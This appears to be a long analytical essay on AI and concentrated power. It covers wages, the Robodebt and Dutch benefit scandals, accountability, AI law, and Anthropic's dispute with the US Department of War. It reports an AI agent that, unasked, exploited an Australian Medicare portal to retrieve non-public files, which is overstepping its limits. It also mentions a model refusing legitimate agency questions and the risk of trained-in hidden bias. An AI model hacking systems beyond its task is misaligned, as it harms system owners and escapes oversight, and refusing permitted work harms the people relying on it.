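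Suppose ten people pack 100 boxes a day, and a machine lets two people pack the same 100. Output per worker has risen from 10 boxes to 50, but the factory has no reason to hire a third person, and eight people are looking for work, so wages may fall. If the machine instead creates new tasks, such as designing or repairing things that nobody made before, employers need more workers and have to pay them more. Owners tend to choose the first kind of machine when workers have no unions, votes or laws to make owners consider the second. Even when additional workers are worth more to employers, employers may keep most of the gain unless workers can bargain for a share.

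Acemoglu and Johnson support this with a thousand years of history. In the 1190s a dean named Herbert built a windmill near Bury St Edmunds, in eastern England, and the local abbot made him take it down because it would compete with the abbey's mills. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that during the Industrial Revolution, British output per worker rose 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 per cent. Wages grew much faster later in the nineteenth century, and Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of this to unions, political reform and technologies that created work. A sceptic could answer that these changes coincided with investment and further invention, so it is hard to know how much bargaining power contributed.

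A more serious reply draws on the work of William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell. On this view, people gain from technology as buyers even when they have little power as workers. Wages also remain at least partly linked to productivity. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found in 2018 that, since the 1970s, each extra percentage point of American productivity growth has been associated with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in typical pay.

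Yet in 2020 Stansbury and Summers also argued that American workers had lost bargaining power, and that this explained much of the fall in their share of national income. The two findings are compatible, because productivity can push wages up while weaker unions and other changes push them down. Nordhaus's average doesn't refute Acemoglu and Johnson either, since an illustrator who loses her job to an image generator gains little from cheaper images.

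The argument that competition will spread the gains from AI also depends on imitators. The innovators Nordhaus studied kept so little of the gains because other firms soon sold something similar for less. In AI, companies that make open-weight models now match the leaders within months, but several of them depend on learning from the leaders' models and on developers continuing to give their work away. If these companies fell several years behind, the leaders could keep a larger share of the gains, and workers would have a greater need for bargaining power.

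## Who answers for the harm when an institution acts through an automated system?

Workers with bargaining power can refuse bad terms in advance, but people already harmed by a ministry or a company need another check on its power, someone who can make it explain its actions and face consequences.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, such as a welfare office, has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a minister's resignation. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because an office that risks nothing is only providing information. Publishing a program's source code isn't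 accountability in his sense unless a specific body examines it and the office may face consequences for what that body finds.

Software can make an institution harder to hold to account at every stage. A family that asks who stopped its benefit may find that no official made the decision, because a program applied a rule that one department wrote, another approved and a contractor coded. The ombudsman may not realise there is anything to investigate, since each letter looks like an ordinary decision. If the program learned its rule from past cases, the office may be unable to explain why the program picked this family. Judges hear appeals one at a time, while the program can repeat a mistake thousands of times a week. The people who ordered the scheme may have left before anyone judges it as a whole.

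### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed at almost all of these points. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, investigated it in unusual detail. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview.

For years the Department of Human Services had compared the earnings that people on benefits declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for detailed pay records. In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three earlier years, mostly online and with as little staff time as possible. It expected the package of measures to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years.

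The officers' work had made the comparison fair. Australian law sets benefits by what a person earns each fortnight, but employers often reported one total for the year. Unless the person supplied better information, the new system divided that total evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that she can earn $150 a fortnight without penalty and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The system averages her yearly income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight and calculates that it should have paid her $425 less in each fortnight when she had no work. It therefore claims 13 × $425 = $5,525, which a 10 per cent penalty raises to $6,077.50, although she received exactly what the law allowed.

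Income averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight, but it goes wrong for people with irregular work. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to an expert witness to the royal commission writing in The Conversation (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*).

The woman in the example could have corrected the record if she still had her payslips. But the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months, and its letters covered earnings from up to five years earlier. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and the department averaged the income of those who did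 not. Some people who logged on and truthfully confirmed their yearly earnings also got a debt, because nobody had warned them what the system would do with the figure.

The government was warned about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, was told in a February 2015 briefing that the plan would need new legislation, and he agreed that officials should work on it. By 3 March the proposal they were preparing for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the department would keep assessing income in the same way.

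By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Its officers had previously taken a year to review that many files. A Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people, and that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. Mothers told the royal commission that their children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

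Several bodies could have stopped the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. But the tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at its first level, and the department did not appeal to the level where a public ruling might have bound it, so each ruling helped one person and left the method in place. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, a senior official misled the office. In 2018 a law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised.

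Even the courts nearly didn't get to decide whether the debts were lawful. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, officials recalculated her debt as zero, which left little of her case to decide. In Deanna Amato's case, which got further, the government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful, and it stopped raising debts from averaging alone.

In 2020 the Australian government agreed to cancel the Robodebt debts and settled a class action, in a settlement worth $1.2 billion according to The New Daily (2023). Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and $112 million was compensation. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54 per cent of the recipients got less than $300, and a quarter got less than $50. Lawyers for the victims later returned to court with evidence from the royal commission, and in September 2025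 the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

The officials who ran the scheme have faced milder consequences. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner concluded that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the service's code of conduct. Agency heads could impose penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion, but not on people who had already left, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*.

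Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). It declined to investigate in June 2024, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. It reversed that decision after its inspector criticised the commission's head for staying involved in a decision about someone he knew. In March 2026 the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the other department during preparation of the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors because it thought the admissible evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. A criminal court could not hear key admissions they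 had made to the NACC.

It cleared the other four, including Morrison, prime minister from 2018 to 2022. Holmes had concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison welcomed the new findings as clearing him of that allegation. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) takes its title from Felicity de Somerville's description of the decision not to seek criminal charges. The welfare agency had taken $11,500 from her bank account without warning.

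### A division sum and a learned model

Robodebt did not use machine learning, and its central calculation was simple arithmetic. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) treat it as a warning about automated decisions in general. They think institutions with an ethical culture and systems of accountability offer the best protection.

Robodebt gives less support to the claim that AI's harms come mainly from its combination with power. Counting Robodebt as a harm from AI turns the claim into one about automation of any kind. But excluding it means accepting that a democratic government did this much damage without AI, which fits the rival view that badly checked power is dangerous whatever tools it has.

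The software made the damage much larger. The flaw came before full automation, since staff in the department's 2015 manual trial already relied on the tax data when people did not respond. But staff working by hand could not have sent 20,000 letters a week. The danger seems to have come from how easily the department could repeat a bad decision, and AI can make many more kinds of decision easy to repeat, perhaps including those that still need a person to read a file. Robodebt is therefore a small, crude example of this danger and indirect evidence for the combination claim.

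A more capable system that read people's bank records might have detected that their earnings were irregular and avoided the mistake. But Robodebt's simplicity helped its victims, because anyone with payslips and a calculator could show that the answer was wrong, and a lawyer could compare the method with the statute. A score from a model trained on thousands of other people's files is much harder to contest.

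When parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal asked why they were under suspicion, the officials they asked didn't know. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past applications to give new ones a risk score. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not being Dutch as a sign of higher risk, and that caseworkers who received high-scoring files weren't told what had raised the score.

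Much of the harm still came from rules and the people who enforced them. The tax authority demanded back a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as parents failing to pay part of their own share of the childcare costs. Many families came under suspicion, whatever their risk score, because officials were investigating their childminding agency. The highest court for such cases upheld the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019. It is therefore not enough to distinguish offices that a court can overrule from offices that no court can, because Dutch parents could go to court and for years the court agreed with the tax authority.

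The consequences were heavier than in Australia, at least formally. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal, but he won the election two months later and led the next government. The state promised wronged parents at least 30,000 euros each. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in 2021 and 3.7 million in 2022, which meant one part of the state paid another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, partly because the tax authority shares the state's immunity. Bovens notes that most European countries give public bodies such immunity, and that Dutch law lets courts convict local authorities but not organs of the central state.

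### Too many people to blame, or the wrong one

Both scandals illustrate what the political theorist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. People also come and go, and Bovens describes an organisation's conduct as often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

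He considers four ways for a forum to deal with this. It can hold the organisation liable, which is simple, but when the organisation is a ministry, taxpayers bear the cost. It can blame the person at the top for everything below, as parliaments do with ministers, even if that person knew little. It can treat every member as equally guilty, which is quick and usually unfair. Or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution, which is fairest but takes the most evidence. Holmes, for example, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. The NACC spent another eleven months on the six people she had referred, and found that two of them had engaged in intentional deception.

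Automation makes that last approach harder. It adds contributors, such as the firm that supplied the model and the people who labelled its training data, and it replaces staff who would have been some of the best witnesses. A compliance officer who has to phone employers about a hundred debts will notice if most of the debts are false, and she can complain, refuse or later testify.

Blame can also fall too quickly on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to take the blame for something they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

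After a self-driving Uber car crashed in 2018, prosecutors in Arizona decided that the company was not criminally liable, but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, whom police accused of watching a television programme on her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The charge had some basis, because watching the road was her job. But the engineers who had switched off the car's emergency brake faced no charges, and Uber had relied on a bored person to notice, within seconds, what the car failed to act on.

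An army that has an officer approve each target in 20 seconds, or a ministry that has a clerk approve each debt, may get someone to blame but very little checking. Australia's Robodebt scheme had removed most of its human operators, which left people on benefits to catch its errors. They had to prove the debt was wrong or pay it.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent, a program that pursues a task by taking actions on computers, broke into an Australian government website although nobody had told it to. OpenAI had asked an unreleased model, which lacked the safeguards of its public products, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance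 scheme, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password and retrieved non-public files.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The more serious failure was the delay before anyone outside the company knew. Emails and text messages that the government released in November show how people learned of the incident.

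| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | Nobody, as far as the documents show |
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the incident during a review of past agent activity | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public | Nobody new, because the agency missed the email |
| 11 September | Staff checked the inbox | Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia |
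| 15 September | Staff confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| 17 September | The agency briefed her advisers | The office of the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | Her office passed on the news | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The prime minister held a press conference | The public |

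The email came 83 days after the break-in, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, had not noticed the intrusion itself. Once it knew, its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". He may have wanted to repair the site first, but the agency also had reason to be embarrassed that its website was old and weak. A body that is meant to hold another to account can be slow to expose it when doing so would also reveal its own failings.

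On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman had declined to come, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical staff. Jo Briskey, who chaired the inquiry, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

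The committee could question OpenAI only because the company had reported itself. The committee could judge OpenAI's conduct, but it could not fine the company and had no practical way to compel a chief executive in San Francisco to attend. Bovens counts public embarrassment as a consequence, and it seems to have had some effect. OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time, and Kwon said the company had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

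Criminal law may not hold anyone responsible when an AI agent hacks a system. Hacking offences usually require a person who meant to get in and knew they had no permission. An AI agent is not a person in law, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its model did. The Australian government is considering whether the breach was illegal and whether to require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI says it would welcome a reporting requirement.

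The incident only partly supports the claim that AI's harms come mainly from its combination with power. The agent got in because it was capable and the portal was out of date, and both would have been true if a small laboratory had run it. OpenAI's power mattered more afterwards, when the company could decide for itself when to tell a government. But its wealth also helped bring the breach to light, and a poorer company might never have found it. After its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

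### What the law asks of developers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act gives different duties to the organisation that develops a system and the one that uses it, called the deployer. It treats some uses as high-risk, including decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must keep records, tell those affected and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. A public authority must also assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights before it first uses the system. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of AI's part in it. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

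These duties would do much to restore the accountability relationship Bovens describes, but they have not yet taken effect. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties on benefit decisions to 2 December 2027, and those on AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

The Act would probably not have applied to Robodebt even if Australia had adopted it. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, but not programs that only follow rules written by people. It would cover the Dutch risk model, but not the tick box that Dutch officials misread as proof of fraud. Europe's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions of any kind, but a government can authorise them by statute if it adds safeguards.

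Other gaps in the Act concern political and military power. Each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public authorities. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could use a program like Lavender without any of these duties. The Act also exempts most research and testing before release, the stage at which OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal.

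American state laws on the most capable models concentrate on developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. California's definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and from what OpenAI has disclosed, the Medicare breach doesn't seem to meet it. If it did, OpenAI would have to report it to California officials, not to the Australians whose server the agent entered. Neither law imposes duties on a welfare office that uses AI. The accord that American AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

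Victims also have difficulty getting compensation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from December 2026, but they compensate only for injury, damaged property and lost data. A parent who has lost only money to a false fraud accusation would have to rely on other laws.

Holmes's proposals cover some of what the AI Act omits, because they concern automation and not just AI. In the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), she recommended providing a clear way to appeal against automated decisions, publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them, and giving a body the power to audit such systems. The government accepted her recommendations, at least in principle. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted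 families* (March 2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions. Holmes doubted that public service reforms would be enough to prevent another Robodebt. She thought prevention would depend on "the will of the government of the day".

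## Who decides what a government may do with a private company's AI?

If a government won't restrain its own use of AI, the company that supplies it can try to limit that use by contract. In 2026 Anthropic tried this with the US Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since September 2025. The department responded by excluding Anthropic from its supply chain under two laws. One court has ruled that the department broke the law, and another has ruled that it did not.

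### The contract and the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in 2025 they got Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Department of Defense cleared Anthropic for top secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

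Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". The surveillance ban did not cover foreigners. The weapons ban did not stop the military from using Claude to support its operations against Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

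In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. A better model might remove his objection to the weapons, but it would strengthen his main objection to the surveillance by making it more effective.

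Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, feared that Anthropic would interfere in operations. He said its leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. An officer would understandably not want to do that during a battle. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

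On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

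Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined under two statutes that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

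### Two statutes and two rulings

Congress wrote supply chain laws to address threats like hidden back doors in foreign equipment. Anthropic challenged the department's use of two such laws, one in a court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2010 | 2018 |
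| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | California, 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

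Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but ruled that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition, which concerns adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a war. Anthropic said it cannot see the department's prompts, and cannot change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government offered no evidence against this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

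That left the department's distrust of Anthropic, which rested largely on the company's statements to the press. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. She also found that they had violated the Fifth Amendment by punishing the company without first giving it a chance to respond.

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation during a war. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets its AI, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. They held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according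 to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that the 2010 law requires a bad motive.

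Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct, because it follows sabotage and malicious functions in the list. Judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it. For instance, a rule against bringing "guns, knives or other objects" into a courtroom doesn't ban handkerchiefs. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. The lawyers writing in National Law Review take this further, suggesting that a software company might count as a supply chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

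The wording of the statutes explains why the courts disagreed about who counts as a supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about free speech. On much the same record, Lin found that officials were punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found an ordinary contract dispute. The majority could point out that the department had kept buying from Anthropic for years while the company campaigned for AI safety. But a customer who can't agree on terms normally buys elsewhere, and Hegseth went far beyond that when he announced that military contractors could have no dealings with Anthropic. Lin was reviewing that announcement among other actions, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower order.

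On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, Law360, 2026), and by 20 November there was no sign of a decision. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

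Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it on department work. Contractors may still use Claude for other work, and Lin's injunction against the wider measures remains in force, according to Mondaq. In October the law firm Steptoe noted in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the department had still not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly.

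### The case for the department

Americans can vote out a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war. Voters and Congress have no such control over Anthropic, whose seven founders arranged to keep a decisive share of the votes after its stock market listing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Defense Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Soldiers also need to know before an operation what their equipment will do. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's terms did not remove that uncertainty, because they left unclear how many people a program must watch before surveillance becomes "mass" and whether the customer or the supplier decides.

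Letting suppliers overrule governments means letting them do so even when their values seem bad. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships. Whether or not he was right, a businessman made a decision about a war that voters would normally expect a government to answer for. People who admire Anthropic's refusal might feel differently about a supplier that refused to help defend Taiwan because it had factories in China.

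These are good reasons for the department to buy its AI elsewhere, which Lin said it was free to do. They are weaker reasons for restricting what other companies buy, although the department has an interest in the software its contractors use to build its weapons. In November, Michael was still complaining that Anthropic barred weapons development and battlefield management. But RedState, which called the D.C. Circuit's decision a significant win for the administration, reports that the company had allowed Claude to be used for weapons development.

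### The case for refusing

"All lawful uses" is a much weaker limit when the law predates the technology. US agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. A shortage of staff used to limit what agencies could do with such records. Once the government had the data, a model could read 1,000 words a day from each of 340 million Americans for about $20 million a year, at the prices in the earlier East German example.

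Congress has also left much of the regulation of autonomous weapons to the department. The department's main directive, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is a real safeguard, but the department wrote it and can change it.

Officials are also the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk with the approval of a secret court. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute used to justify it had never authorised it. For years, a supplier that had agreed to "all lawful uses" would have had little basis for objecting, while one that had set its own written limits on use could have refused from the start.

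Such a refusal doesn't take control of the armed forces away from an elected government. The company only declines to take part, and the government can look for another supplier or do the work itself. If the company also thinks its product will fail at a task, it has the same reason to refuse as a manufacturer that won't certify a crane for a heavier load than it was built to lift.

Anthropic's restrictions were nevertheless a weak check. By its own account, the company had no technical way to enforce the contract's bans on how Claude Gov was used and could not directly see what the department did with it. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had not raised such concerns. Anthropic could also afford to lose the business, since investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. A small company whose main customer was the department would find it much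 harder to refuse.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The clauses it published allow the department to use its AI for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, the company added a ban on intentionally using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said it would also keep control of its own safety software. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed that protection as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

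OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms differ mainly in the clause on weapons. OpenAI ruled out what the law and the department's policies already prohibited, and said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing. This protects against later changes to the rules, but not against existing gaps in them. Anthropic wanted to exclude lethal autonomous warfare even where the rules allowed it.

Google's terms reportedly gave the company less control. The technology news site The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let its AI be used for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly says that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" in classified systems, according to press reports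 in February.

All four companies therefore left the department wide freedom, and three of them stated some limit on surveillance or weapons. Only Anthropic kept its limits after the department said they were unacceptable.

### What legislation could do

Phone companies faced a similar choice long before AI developers did. Qwest reportedly refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records after the attacks of September 2001, and the agency collected records from other companies. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of records from all phone companies.

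A law on military AI could bind the department whichever supplier it used. It would also cover software the department wrote itself and open-weight models running on its own computers, where there may be no supplier able to refuse. Legislators could require a warrant before officials use AI to search Americans' purchased data, and a named officer's approval for each lethal strike. They could also give inspectors access to classified records of how officers used the software, and let people sue over unlawful surveillance. A supplier can demand some of these safeguards in a contract, but it can't give the people under surveillance new rights.

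Legislation also answers the objection that nobody elected the supplier, because elected representatives would set the limits. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to restrict the department's use of AI for autonomous killing, domestic mass surveillance and launching nuclear weapons.

Congress could also vote to allow what Anthropic refused, and officials can break a law or interpret it in secret. The phone records programme, for example, ran for years under a statute that didn't authorise it. A law on military AI would therefore need inspectors or courts that could discover violations without waiting for a leak.

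The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". He signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic. According to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit, it calls for companies to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and set up a board committee.

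An outside auditor may still find problems that a company has missed or hidden, and a company that breaks a public promise risks embarrassment. But the reported terms concern how companies control their own systems. They would not stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance or protect a supplier that refused to help with it.

### A refusal trained into the model

The conflict over contract terms fits the claim that AI's harms come mainly from its combination with power. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the government conceded that the model was no riskier than its competitors. The two sides disagreed about who could decide how it was used. Amodei's concern about surveillance also depends on the state's power to demand records and arrest people. But the dispute was about possible harm, and no public evidence shows that the department had used Claude for mass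 surveillance of Americans.

The D.C. Circuit also relied on Claude's behaviour. According to Steptoe, the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and argued that people could die if it refused to cooperate during a military operation. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved the problem. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat.

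The worry is still reasonable, and signing the department's contract would not have removed it. A model can refuse a legitimate order, or carry out a terrible one, in a situation that nobody thought to test. That danger comes at least partly from the technology and also applies to other developers' models, so replacing Claude with a competitor would not remove it.

A trained refusal is more powerful than a contractual one because it can work even when the developer cannot see what its customer is doing. It could block illegal surveillance ordered by an official, or block an officer's defence of a city under attack. It could also give the developer hidden influence over government, if the model were trained to favour the developer's interests. The department would then need to test the model for this bias, and the public would still need protection from a model that obeyed the department's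 every order.

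## Could AI free rulers and owners from needing other people's cooperation?

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out of the chamber. The soldiers never did, and a colonel told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the building. About two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, the lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in before dawn.

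Rulers need soldiers to shoot people, officials to process arrests, and workers to produce the goods and pay the taxes that support both. Any of them can refuse or work slowly. In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie concluded that a tyrant would fall if his subjects merely stopped serving him. Subjects usually have trouble stopping together, but the possibility limits what most rulers try.

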